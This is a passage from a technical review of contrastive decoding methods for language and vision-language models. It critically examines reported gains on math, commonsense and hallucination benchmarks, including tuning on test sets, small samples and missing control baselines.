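The results on other tasks were much less consistent. ASDiv and SVAMP are also sets of mathematical word problems, AQuA has algebra problems with five answer options, and MATH is much harder. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA need everyday knowledge. For the last column, O'Brien and Lewis made up multiplications and subtractions with numbers of up to four digits, which the models had to complete without any story around them. Each cell gives the score with ordinary decoding and then with α = 0.5:

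| Expert | ASDiv | SVAMP | AQuA | MATH | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | Bare arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 40.2 → 39.7 | 27.3 → 31.5 | 21.0 → 19.0 | 3.0 → 2.9 | 40.0 → 37.3 | 59.2 → 58.3 | 31.0 → 30.9 |
| 13B | 49.0 → 52.0 | 39.4 → 43.1 | 18.1 → 16.0 | 4.2 → 3.8 | 60.4 → 58.5 | 64.5 → 65.5 | 36.3 → 35.6 |
| 30B | 60.1 → 62.5 | 55.9 → 59.3 | 23.8 → 29.8 | 6.9 → 8.1 | 66.4 → 62.8 | 68.7 → 67.6 | 52.3 → 52.2 |
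| 65B | 67.2 → 71.9 | 69.1 → 67.8 | 33.3 → 36.9 | 10.6 → 10.3 | 77.5 → 77.1 | 69.5 → 71.5 | 58.4 → 57.6 |

(Guessing would score 20% on AQuA, so the two smaller models' results there mean nothing.)

MATH scores fell for three of the four experts, though by less than half a point. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the contrast amplifies skills the expert has learned better than the amateur, so it can't help with problems far beyond both. They give the same explanation for the lack of improvement when the models answered without writing out steps, since LLaMA-65B then solved only 13.5% of the GSM8K problems.

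CommonsenseQA needs a different explanation, because the models did fairly well on it and still lost accuracy. The loss was smallest for the 65B expert, and O'Brien and Lewis attribute this to its larger lead over the amateur. But the 7B expert, with the smallest lead, gained on GSM8K and SVAMP, so the size of the lead can't be the only factor. Chang and colleagues' theory treats the contrast as an extrapolation to a larger model. They suspect that the trend they extrapolate is less regular on some tasks, which would then need a smaller coefficient.

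The contrast also lowered factual recall. LLaMA-65B fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA, and correcting for that test's overly strict scoring still leaves a gap of about 2 points. It also fell from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. Neither test used a prompt for written reasoning steps. Penalising correct answers to which even a small model assigns high probability would produce such losses, and Gema and colleagues later found similar losses when they subtracted an 8B model's predictions from those of Llama-3-70B.

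In a further test, LLaMA-65B ranked ready-made answers instead of writing its own. Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the paper reports average scores of 72.4 with ordinary scoring, 74.9 at α = 0.5 and 74.5 at α = 1. However, the individual scores in the same table average 72.4, 73.5 and 73.1, so the real gain is about 1 point rather than 2.5. Most of it comes from two benchmarks. At α = 0.5, the score rose from 84.2 to 87.4 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short text, and from 56.1 to 59.5 on the harder half of ARC, a school science test. The other six scores changed by 1 point or less.

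### What makes a useful amateur

O'Brien and Lewis tried several references for LLaMA-65B on GSM8K, all with α = 0.5:

| Reference | Score |
|---|---|
| none (ordinary decoding) | 51.0 |
| 1.5B model | 56.8 |
| 7B model, 10% of the way through training | 57.0 |
| 7B model, 23% of the way through training | 56.8 |
| 7B model, fully trained | 49.9 |
| the 65B model itself, shown wrong worked examples | 52.0 |
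| 1.5B model, shown wrong worked examples | 54.7 |

An amateur doesn't have to be small. Of the three 7B references, an early checkpoint worked as well as the 1.5B model, while the fully trained one slightly hurt performance. O'Brien and Lewis read this as a sign that the contrast emphasises what a model learns late in training. They didn't use early checkpoints in their main experiments because the results might depend on the order of the training data.

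The kind of mistake an amateur makes seems to matter as well as the number. The fully trained 7B model solves only 10.7% of GSM8K problems, and subtracting it did harm, while the 65B model with wrong worked examples still solves 41.3%, and subtracting it helped slightly. *LightReasoner* gives the usual summary, that contrastive decoding needs a large enough gap in ability, but a gap in task scores can't fully explain these results. A useful amateur has to favour the expert's mistakes but not the steps the expert gets right.

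The wrong examples came from incorrect solutions by the 7B model. They were meant to make the 65B model imitate the model family's typical errors, but they only lowered its score from 51.2% to 41.3%. It scored just 13.5% when the examples had no written steps, so a model can apparently learn to work through a problem in stages even from incorrect examples. Using prompts with the wrong examples as the reference improved the four experts' scores by only 0.1 to 1.6 points.

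O'Brien and Lewis also tested whether the plausibility filter alone explained the gains, by keeping the filter and setting α to zero. This helped when they sampled a single solution, as expected, because the filter brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. The benefit disappeared as they voted over more samples, while the full method kept its lead. The filter can't explain the greedy results either, because it never removes the top token, so greedy decoding is unchanged when α is zero.

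### Why the solutions improved

Longer solutions and better formatting do not explain the gain in accuracy. Across 26,000 sampled solutions, the contrast raised accuracy from 44.6% to 51.1%, but solution length barely changed, and the share with a readable final answer rose only from 95.2% to 95.6%. Better calculation is also an unlikely explanation, since all four expert models did slightly worse on bare arithmetic with the contrast.

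O'Brien and Lewis favour the explanation that the contrast improves reasoning by reducing copying. Solutions made with it repeated fewer words from the question, which makes sense if small models tend to repeat their input. Less copying might leave room for more useful steps. But they didn't test whether solutions that copy less are more often correct, so the drop in copying may accompany the improvement without causing it. Automatic scores for the quality of written reasoning did not differ significantly with and without the contrast.

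They also sorted the errors in 100 randomly chosen problems by hand:

| Main error | Ordinary decoding | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| arithmetic | 4 | 8 |
| missing step | 22 | 20 |
| misunderstanding | 24 | 21 |
| runaway repetition | 4 | 3 |
| total | 54 | 52 |

They conclude from this that the contrast is worse at arithmetic but better at logical reasoning. The numbers are too small to support that. Missing steps fell by two and misunderstandings by three. Even the doubling of arithmetic errors, from 4 to 8, could easily be chance, since 12 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 39% of the time. The sample also shows little of the effect it was meant to explain, because the two methods differ by 2 points on these 100 problems and by almost 6 on the full test. The separate arithmetic test makes it plausible that the benefit comes from choosing the steps rather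 than calculating them, but nobody has shown this directly with these models.

### Llama 2, before and after chat training

O'Brien and Lewis mostly tested base models. Their one instruction-tuned expert was the 11B version of FLAN-T5, paired with an 80-million-parameter amateur. Contrastive decoding raised its GSM8K score from 16.4% to 17.1% at α = 0.5 and to 17.4% at α = 1, although its training tasks had included GSM8K. They said the effect on larger, tuned models still needed testing.

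Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, ran that test on Llama 2. (Their lead author isn't the one who proposed CAD.) The amateur was TinyLlama, a 1.1B base model, and m was again 0.1. They tried five coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best for each dataset, which flatters the method a little. Beam search, in the last column, follows several partial solutions at once and keeps the most probable. These are GSM8K scores:

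| Model | Greedy | Contrastive | Best α | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.87 | 17.21 | 0.3 | 17.21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.81 | 33.36 | 0.3 | 29.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.39 | 63.91 | 0.9 | 59.44 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 24.79 | 26.46 | 0.7 | 28.81 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.57 | 36.62 | 0.7 | 39.73 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 51.93 | 52.24 | 0.1 | 50.87 |

The 2023 result also held for the base models with a different amateur, and here the gain grew steadily with the size of the expert. Contrastive decoding was the best of 14 decoding methods for the 13B and 70B base models. Chat training removed most of this advantage. The 70B chat model gained 0.3 points from contrastive decoding, or about four problems, and the two smaller chat models did better with beam search, which needs no second model.

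Shi, Yang and colleagues cite the models' confidence as one reason. When they sampled solutions to GSM8K problems from the 7B models, the average entropy of the next-token predictions was 1.05 for the base model and 0.27 for the chat model. When a model is that sure of the next word, the decoder has fewer plausible words to choose from, and the filter often leaves only one. The amateur, TinyLlama, may also have contributed. It had no chat training, so subtracting its predictions from a chat model's also amplified the difference between a chat assistant and a plain text predictor, which has little to do with mathematics. The prompts differed too, with eight worked examples for the base models and none for the chat models.

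The method again had less effect on other tasks. Across the six models, it changed scores by between −0.8 and +1.2 points on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. The 7B base model lost a quarter of a point on CommonsenseQA even with the best of the five coefficients, though it gained 3 points on StrategyQA.

The best coefficient also varied widely. LLaMA-65B had performed much worse at α = 1, yet Llama 2 70B did best on GSM8K at 0.9, the highest value tested. When Shi, Yang and colleagues fixed one coefficient for all datasets, the 7B base model's average performance relative to the best method on each dataset fell by 9.4 points. A developer who doesn't know in advance what users will ask can't tune α for each task, so published gains from tuned coefficients are optimistic for general use.

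### Making an amateur out of the expert

Many models have no smaller counterpart with the same vocabulary. *Distillation Contrastive Decoding* (Phan, Tran and Phan, 2024) therefore uses one model as both expert and amateur. The prompt contains correct worked examples in the full-context pass and wrong ones in the reference pass. The reference pass also runs with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the model's attention weights. Another version replaced dropout with quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely.

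They compared the method with greedy decoding and with ordinary contrastive decoding, where a smaller amateur was available:

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, smaller amateur | GSM8K, dropout | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, smaller amateur | StrategyQA, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.32 | 15.39 | 17.28 | 60.04 | 61.62 | 65.15 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.42 | 32.83 | 33.21 | 65.20 | 69.90 | 71.10 |
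| Mistral-7B | 42.23 | none | 48.98 | 69.04 | none | 74.02 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 12.74 | none | 15.47 | 60.00 | none | 62.40 |

Phan and colleagues' method beat greedy decoding in every row, but its advantage over using a smaller amateur model is less certain. On GSM8K with Llama 2 13B, the advantage is 0.4 points, or five problems. On StrategyQA, they set α between 0.8 and 0.9 for their own method but left it at 0.5 for the smaller amateur, so part of the difference may come from α.

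Dropout accounted for less than half of the gain on GSM8K. With wrong examples alone, Llama 2 7B scored 16.00% and the 13B model 31.62%, so dropout added 1.3 and 1.6 points. The best results usually came from switching off 20% to 40% of the attention weights. Combining quantization with the wrong examples gave no further gain for these two models on GSM8K.

Wrong examples worked better here than they had for O'Brien and Lewis, but the two prompts differed in more than whether their reasoning was correct. On GSM8K, the full prompt had eight examples and the reference prompt had three. The StrategyQA reference prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, pairs each question with an unrelated answer, such as a question about planting trees with an answer about hamsters. Subtracting the predictions made with that prompt could reward staying on topic as much as reasoning correctly.

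StrategyQA results for the original method are also noisy. Phan and colleagues ran ordinary contrastive decoding on the first LLaMA models too, and it raised the 7B model's score by 3.0 points and lowered the 13B model's by 2.8. O'Brien and Lewis had found the reverse, a loss of 0.9 points for the 7B model and a gain of 1.0 for the 13B. The two studies used different prompts, which was apparently enough to reverse the effect.

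Phan and colleagues tested only base models and left instruction-tuned ones for future work. Heisler, Sadri and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding*, applied the idea to models that companies have fine-tuned for a particular task. Their expert is the fine-tuned model and their amateur is the same model before fine-tuning, so the subtraction amplifies what the model learned in fine-tuning. They report a 5.54% improvement on GSM8K. *LightReasoner* (2025) moves the contrast into training, so only one model has to run afterwards.

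Measurements on more recent models suggest that the two passes now agree most of the time. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much the expert and amateur differed on the token that the contrast ranked first. They paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a 1B amateur or its own base version, and Qwen3-8B with a 1.7B amateur, and tested them on GSM8K and a broad multiple-choice test. At 64% of positions, the absolute value of log(F / R) was below 0.25, so at α = 0.5 the contrast changed that token's probability by a factor of at most 1.13 before normalization. At 19% of positions, the two models' probabilities differed by a factor of at least 2.7. Even a few such positions can matter, because changing one early step in a solution can change everything after it.

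## Reasoning with a perturbed copy of the context

When a model answers from a document, the reference pass can leave the document out. In a long chain of thought, much of the evidence is the model's own earlier text, such as an equation it set up or a number it calculated. Researchers have therefore made one model its own reference by altering the worked examples, the solution so far or the computation inside the model. C3D, from the Findings of ACL 2026, splits the problem into premises. Using one model for both passes avoids the need for a smaller model with the same vocabulary, but the alteration must lower the probability of the correct next step more than that of the wrong ones, because the subtraction raises the scores of whatever the alteration makes less likely.

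### Worked examples without the working

Shim, Chek and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Augmentation with Logit Contrast for Enhanced Reasoning in Language Models*, altered the prompt in a way that seems well suited to reasoning. Their full prompt had eight examples with the steps written out, and one of their reference prompts had eight examples with only questions and answers. They combined the predictions from the two prompts with the CAD formula, hoping to favour text that a model writes only when it reasons step by step.

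| Model | α | GSM8K | AQuA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 41.3 | 30.3 | 47.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5 | 42.2 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 41.6 | 29.9 | 39.2 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0 | 34.3 | 19.3 | 24.5 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 24.1 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.8 | 31.6 | 21.7 | 24.9 |

Mistral gained at most about a point on the mathematics tests and lost 8 to 21 points on CommonsenseQA. Phi-1.5 lost accuracy on GSM8K and scored close to chance on the other two tests. Shim and colleagues chose α = 0.8 because Mistral scored 64.6% with it in a trial on 200 CommonsenseQA questions. The trial was a poor guide to their main results, in which Mistral scored 39.2%.

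The design has a weakness that may explain the small effect on mathematics. Both passes include the partial solution in their context, so once the model has written a few steps, the reference pass will probably continue them regardless of the examples in its prompt. The two predictions should differ most at the first word, where one prompt leads the model to begin a sentence and the other to give a bare answer.

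### Intervening only at uncertain tokens

Most tokens in a chain of thought are almost fully predictable. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured this on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, using problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is close to the 0.69 of an even choice between two tokens. The paper calls these uncertain tokens "forking tokens" because the solution can often go in different directions there.

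Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, apply the contrast only at such tokens. Their method, Minimal Test-Time Intervention, works like this:

1. The model makes its ordinary prediction, and the decoder computes the entropy.
2. If the entropy is at or below a threshold, the decoder picks a token as usual.
3. If it is above the threshold, the decoder temporarily adds the words "OUTPUT ERROR" to the end of the text and runs the model on them. The next prediction is the reference, which the decoder subtracts with α = 0.5.

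The reference pass still includes the whole problem and solution so far, followed by two words that are meant to make its predictions worse.

Yang and colleagues tested restricting the contrast to uncertain tokens on AIME 2024, averaging eight sampled runs of Qwen3-8B. The model scored 73.75% with ordinary decoding and 73.34% with the contrast at every token. Applying the contrast only where the entropy was 1.5 or less lowered the score to 71.67%, while applying it only above 1.5, which was about 2% of tokens, raised it to 78.34%. The ordinary choice is usually fine when the model is confident, so changing it there is more likely to do harm.

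These are their AIME 2024 scores for five models:

| Model | Ordinary | Every token | Above 0.1 | Above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 | Above 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.17 | 48.33 | 57.08 | 51.67 | 62.92 | 60.00 | 58.75 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 60.00 | 65.00 | 65.00 | 68.34 | 71.25 | 63.33 | 65.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.75 | 73.34 | 76.60 | 77.08 | 75.42 | 78.34 | 75.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.33 | 75.42 | 79.58 | 80.83 | 81.67 | 78.33 | 80.00 |
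| Qwen3-32B | 79.58 | 72.92 | 82.92 | 84.58 | 82.92 | 82.50 | 77.92 |

Most settings beat ordinary decoding, but the scores vary too much to trust any single result. With the threshold at 2.0, Ling-mini-2.0 gained 5 points although the method intervened at only 0.01% of its tokens. A gain that large from so few changes looks more like sampling luck than an effect of the method, although a single token can redirect a solution.

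Yang and colleagues report their largest average gain, 9.28 points, for DeepSeek-R1-7B with greedy decoding on a mix of science, mathematics and programming tests. A third of that gain comes from one science test, GPQA-Diamond, where the score rose from 29.29% to 51.52%. They say that ordinary greedy decoding had produced highly repetitive text on that test, so the contrast partly made up for a poor baseline. Qwen3-32B gained only 1 point on the same mix.

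It is also unclear what the words "OUTPUT ERROR" do. Yang and colleagues found that "apple" and even "OUTPUT CORRECT" also improved on ordinary decoding, though less than "OUTPUT ERROR" did, and did not explain why. One possible reason is that the reference predicts the word after an interruption rather than the next word of the unfinished sentence. Subtracting that prediction would favour words that continue the sentence, whatever the interruption meant.

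### Masking the confident tokens

Tang, Gao and colleagues, in *Thinking by Subtraction*, also intervene at uncertain steps, but they damage the solution itself. Confidence-Driven Contrastive Decoding (CCD) keeps a second copy of the chain of thought in which placeholders cover the tokens that the model was surest of. At each step:

1. The model makes its ordinary prediction from the intact text. The decoder scores its confidence from the k most likely tokens, as C = −(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₖ) / k.
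2. The decoder compares C with the scores in a sliding window of recent tokens. A score below a low percentile of the window marks a low-confidence step, and a score above a higher percentile marks a high-confidence one. Until the window is full, neither label applies.
3. The second copy grows by one token. If the token was a high-confidence one, a placeholder goes in its place, such as the special token that normally marks the end of a document. The question stays intact.
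4. At a low-confidence step, the decoder takes a reference prediction from the second copy and applies the usual rule. At any other step, it keeps the ordinary logits.
5. The decoder samples a token and adds it to the intact text.

The confidence score rises when one token dominates, because the other tokens have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are very negative. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 give a score of 1.30, and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08.

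The score doesn't always rank confidence the same way as entropy. An almost even choice between two tokens, at 0.4995 each with 0.001 for a third, scores 2.77, while a clear favourite at 0.90, with two others at 0.05 each, scores 2.03. The unlikely candidates dominate the average, so a high score can indicate confidence even when two tokens are almost equally likely.

Because the sliding window makes the labels relative, some tokens will usually count as low-confidence even in an easy stretch of the solution, whereas a fixed entropy threshold can flag none there.

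The second copy needs its own key-value cache, the store of intermediate results that saves a model from reprocessing earlier tokens. A placeholder changes the results for everything after it, so the two copies can't share one. The model has to process each new token in both, even at steps where it subtracts nothing. (The printed pseudocode disagrees with the formula about which token to hide. The formula covers the confident token, and the pseudocode covers the one before it.)

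### Results on competition problems

Tang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on AIME and on two university-run competitions from 2025, HMMT and BRUMO. Each score is the average of eight sampled runs:

| Model | Decoding | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | ordinary | 73.33 | 63.75 | 61.67 | 42.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | Minimal Test-Time Intervention | 72.38 | 66.81 | 67.08 | 40.00 |
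| Qwen3-4B | CCD | 77.08 | 67.92 | 65.00 | 46.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | ordinary | 73.75 | 67.91 | 69.58 | 44.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | Minimal Test-Time Intervention | 76.67 | 69.46 | 70.00 | 53.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | CCD | 78.75 | 71.67 | 72.50 | 47.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | ordinary | 79.58 | 68.75 | 72.84 | 49.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | Minimal Test-Time Intervention | 81.67 | 73.95 | 73.64 | 50.21 |
| Qwen3-14B | CCD | 81.67 | 73.75 | 75.00 | 50.83 |

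CCD beat ordinary decoding in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 3.4 points. This consistency is the best evidence for it, but the comparisons aren't independent because all three models were tested on the same problems.

CCD's individual gains are small in absolute terms. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so eight runs produce 240 solutions, and Qwen3-8B's gain of 5 points on AIME 2024 is 12 more correct solutions. It got 9 more on AIME 2025 and 8 more on HMMT, where Minimal Test-Time Intervention got 21 more. Any of CCD's three gains could come from a couple of problems that the model usually failed without it and usually solved with it.

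Tang and colleagues report no confidence intervals. If every problem had a 75% chance of being solved, each eight-run average would have a standard error of 2.8 points, and the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 4. The real standard errors are lower because the model almost always solves some problems and almost never solves others, but a single gain of 3 to 5 points is still weak evidence of a real improvement.

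The AIME 2025 scores are also too favourable, because Tang and colleagues tuned the two confidence thresholds on that test. They tried four pairs of settings, which changed the scores by these amounts, in points, compared with ordinary decoding:

| Thresholds (low, high) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
| 3 and 5 | +1.3 | +3.8 | +2.5 |
| 3 and 8 | +3.3 | +2.9 | +4.8 |
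| 3 and 10 | +4.2 | +0.4 | +5.0 |

The main results use the best setting for each model and imply an average gain of 4.3 points on AIME 2025, compared with 2.7 points across all four settings. Tang and colleagues write that every setting beat ordinary decoding, but the first gave the 8B model no gain. They used the tuned settings unchanged on the other three tests, so the average gain there, 3.1 points, is a fairer measure.

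The results give little basis for ranking the two methods. CCD scored higher in eight of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and the same in one. The size of its lead on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-8B depends on whose run of the other method is used. Yang and colleagues' own best score was 78.34, one solution out of 240 behind CCD's 78.75. There is also a problem with the table's scores for the other method, since five of its nine AIME and HMMT figures, including 72.38 and 50.21, can't be averages of eight runs on 30 problems.

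### Shorter solutions on AIME only

With Qwen3-8B, CCD substantially shortened solutions on AIME and produced fewer hesitation words such as "wait". Solution length hardly changed on HMMT and BRUMO. Tang and colleagues conclude that the method trims overlong reasoning and leaves stable reasoning alone. But accuracy still rose by about 3 points on HMMT and BRUMO, so trimming can't explain all of the gains.

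In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) found that in runs that ended correctly, Qwen3-32B wrote 32% to 69% of its chain of thought after the right answer had first appeared, depending on the benchmark. To shorten the reasoning, they had a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, read the text so far twice, once with an instruction to go straight to the answer and once with an instruction to double-check every step. The decoder adds five times the difference between its two predictions to the large model's logits.

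This removed 31% of the thinking tokens across seven benchmarks, mostly from the part after the answer. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower, which Luo and Chen treat as unchanged, so cutting a lot of rechecking needn't make a model more accurate. Applying the same adjustments to randomly chosen candidates changed length by only 1%, so the effect depends on which words the contrast penalises.

The other two methods have opposite explanations. On questions that Minimal Test-Time Intervention corrected, Yang and colleagues saw more words like "however", "wait" and "alternatively", and suggest that the contrast helped the model abandon a bad line of thought. Tang and colleagues say CCD helps by suppressing stray alternatives. Each explanation could be true of its own method, but counting words like "however" doesn't show whether a solution is improving.

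### Whether a less certain reference favours the right token

Tang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for hiding high-confidence tokens. The reasoning depends on these tokens, so hiding them makes the reference prediction less certain. Subtracting this less certain prediction sharpens the original one at the steps where it was weakest. In their tests, hiding high-confidence tokens produced a less certain reference prediction than hiding other tokens did.

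The trouble is in the second step. Suppose that at some point in a solution the model gives a wrong step a probability of 0.50, the right step 0.40 and everything else 0.10. Each of these references is less certain than that:

| Reference: wrong, right, other | After subtraction at α = 1: wrong, right, other |
|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.60, 0.38, 0.02 |
| 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.52, 0.03 |
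| 0.25, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.72, 0.26, 0.02 |

Subtracting the first reference acts like lowering the temperature, so it strengthens the wrong step, which was already more probable. Subtracting the second makes the right step more probable than the wrong one. The third has the same entropy as the second, but subtracting it makes the wrong step much more probable. The reference's entropy therefore can't determine whether the subtraction helps. Subtraction raises the right step's probability relative to the wrong step's only if masking cuts the right step's probability by a larger factor.

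The contrast may often favor correct steps, because they tend to depend on earlier results, while a wrong step may be a guess that would look plausible after almost any text. But a wrong step can depend on earlier text just as strongly. If the model wrote a wrong number with high confidence and is about to repeat it, hiding that number in the perturbed context makes the repetition less likely there, and subtracting that context's predictions then promotes the mistake.

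Experiments give little support to the idea that sharpening alone helps. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* reports that lowering the temperature at forking tokens hurt accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it elsewhere. If sharpening the prediction at uncertain steps were enough, the lower temperature should have helped. Any real benefit from CCD therefore probably comes from reordering the candidates. A direct test would lower the temperature at the same low-confidence steps and compare the scores.

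Tang and colleagues' measurements don't settle the question. CCD raised the average confidence score at low-confidence steps from 6.36 to 6.67, but subtracting a flatter prediction would tend to do that whether the leading token was right or wrong. Confidence also rose slightly in correct solutions, from 18.89 to 18.98, and fell in incorrect ones, from 15.25 to 14.70. The fall could be a side effect of the gain in accuracy. If CCD fixes the easier failures, those that remain are on harder problems, where the model is less confident anyway.

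### An earlier loop as the reference

Looped language models can provide a reference prediction without any change to the text. They run the same block of layers several times, refining their internal representation on each pass. Huginn-0125 loops 32 times and Ouro-1.4B loops 4 times. *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park) subtracts an early loop's prediction from the last loop's, much as DoLa does with layers. It uses the equivalent of an α between 0.11 and 0.43.

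They also built a control that bears on the sharpening argument. It adds random noise to the final internal numbers and uses the resulting prediction as the reference, so the reference is worse but in no particular direction. These are the scores with greedy token choice:

| Model | Reference | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | none | 33.21 | 13.60 | 24.39 | 40.74 | 54.02 |
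| Huginn-0125 | "OUTPUT ERROR" at uncertain tokens | 33.51 | 15.20 | 25.00 | 42.06 | 54.19 |
| Huginn-0125 | noisy copy | 33.36 | 14.20 | 23.78 | 42.59 | 53.14 |
| Huginn-0125 | earlier loop | 36.62 | 15.60 | 30.49 | 42.06 | 55.24 |
| Ouro-1.4B | none | 78.70 | 50.20 | 69.50 | 72.75 | 64.00 |
| Ouro-1.4B | "OUTPUT ERROR" at uncertain tokens | 76.88 | 54.20 | 70.73 | 74.07 | 65.07 |
| Ouro-1.4B | noisy copy | 77.03 | 51.00 | 71.95 | 71.16 | 64.72 |
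| Ouro-1.4B | earlier loop | 81.05 | 51.40 | 74.39 | 74.60 | 66.81 |

The average gain was 2.7 points with the earlier loop, 1.0 with Minimal Test-Time Intervention and 0.2 with the noisy copy. The gain evidently depends on what kind of errors the reference makes. The comparison favours the earlier loop, though, because Yu, So and Park tuned its settings for each benchmark and gave the noisy copy only one setting. With one fixed setting per model, the earlier loop's average gain was 1.8 points, and most of that came from Huginn.

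The Huginn result on GSM8K is more statistically reliable than any AIME result because GSM8K has far more problems. Average accuracy over four random starting states rose from 32.98% to 35.88%, with 95% confidence intervals of less than a percentage point either way. But both models are small, and Huginn fails about two thirds of these school math problems, so the result may not hold for strong reasoning models.

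Yu, So and Park apply the contrast at every token and argue that it mostly affects hard ones. They call a token hard if its lead over the runner-up was at least 1.5 logits larger at some earlier loop than at the last. About 11% of tokens met this definition. On GSM8K, the contrast added 3.2 points when applied to every token, 2.5 when applied only to hard tokens and 1.4 when applied only to the rest. Limiting it to hard tokens therefore kept most of the gain. The contrast also helped a little on the other tokens, which it did not do in Yang and colleagues' test on AIME.

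A second experiment provides much weaker evidence. It replaced up to five tokens at random in correct GSM8K solutions with other likely candidates. This made 53% of the answers wrong when the tokens were hard and 31% when they were easy. But the rest of each solution stayed the same, so an altered number in the middle couldn't affect the later steps. The test mainly measures how often the replacements fell on the final answer or its required wording.

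Subtracting the earlier loop's predictions fixed about three GSM8K answers for every two it broke. One of the broken answers is another example of the penalty on obvious answers. Greedy decoding had correctly written 43 × 3 = 129, and the contrast changed this to 1,293. After the "1", both loops ranked "2" first, but the earlier loop gave it a slightly higher probability, so the subtraction penalised the correct digit and the model wrote a comma instead.

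## Whether the contrast causes the gain, and what it costs

A contrastive decoder usually differs from its baseline in several ways at once. Besides subtracting a reference, it may filter out unlikely tokens, sample less randomly, write shorter answers and use a coefficient that its designers tuned. Any of these could raise a score, and each has a control that would expose it:

| Rival explanation | Control |
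|---|---|
| sampling becomes more concentrated | greedy decoding or a lower temperature, without the contrast |
| the plausibility filter does the work | the filter alone, with α = 0 |
| every answer shifts the same way, for example towards "yes" | a fixed bonus for that answer, and a test set where the model already gives it too often |
| answers get shorter, and the metric rewards this | answer lengths, and a grader that judges meaning |
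| the designers tuned the settings on the test | the same settings on new data |
| any disturbance of the scores would help | random noise of the same size |

### The challenge from vision-language models

These controls have weakened the evidence for contrastive decoding most in models that take images as input. Such models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, and the method became a popular remedy. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that it doesn't reduce the problem at all.

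The study examined three methods. Visual contrastive decoding adds noise to the image in the reference pass, instruction contrastive decoding adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding keeps only the parts of the image that receive the least attention. The main test, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the correct answer is "yes" for half of them.

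Visual contrastive decoding subtracts the model's predictions for a noisy image. Given such an image, LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly answers "no", so the subtraction favours "yes" whether or not the object asked about is there. On one set of questions, the method raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% with greedy decoding to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time with greedy decoding, that share rose to 63.3% and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

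Yin and colleagues then tried two crude substitutes that also push answers toward "yes". One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. Across three models and three sets of questions, visual contrastive decoding gained an average of 0.8 points over greedy decoding, the added prompt gained 1.1 and the forced "yes" gained 1.6. The forced "yes" beat visual contrastive decoding in all nine comparisons.

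The third substitute, for experiments that sample the answer, was the filter alone. In one example, the model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" the remaining 8.8%, which is how often sampling gets the question wrong. With m = 0.1, the cut-off is 9.1%, which removes "yes", so sampling always picks "no", as greedy decoding would. On a second image collection, the filter alone gained an average of 1.4 points over plain sampling, compared with 0.9 for instruction contrastive decoding, 1.2 for self-introspective decoding and 2.0 for visual contrastive decoding.

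Yin and colleagues conclude that the filter accounts for nearly all the gains. That holds for two of the methods, but the filter reproduced only about 70% of the gain from visual contrastive decoding, which scored higher than the filter in all nine comparisons. Even so, sampling was a weak baseline. On the hardest set, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 76.4% when visual contrastive decoding was combined with sampling, and 80.9% with plain greedy decoding. With greedy decoding throughout, visual and self-introspective contrastive decoding each worsened all six results on four other image benchmarks.

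Bendre, Gupta and colleagues took the criticism further in July 2026, in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They added one fixed number to the log-odds of "yes" on all 9,000 POPE questions. The best value raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 85.49% to 86.86%, above all three contrastive methods. (They picked that value on the test questions themselves, but one number can't fit 9,000 questions very closely.)

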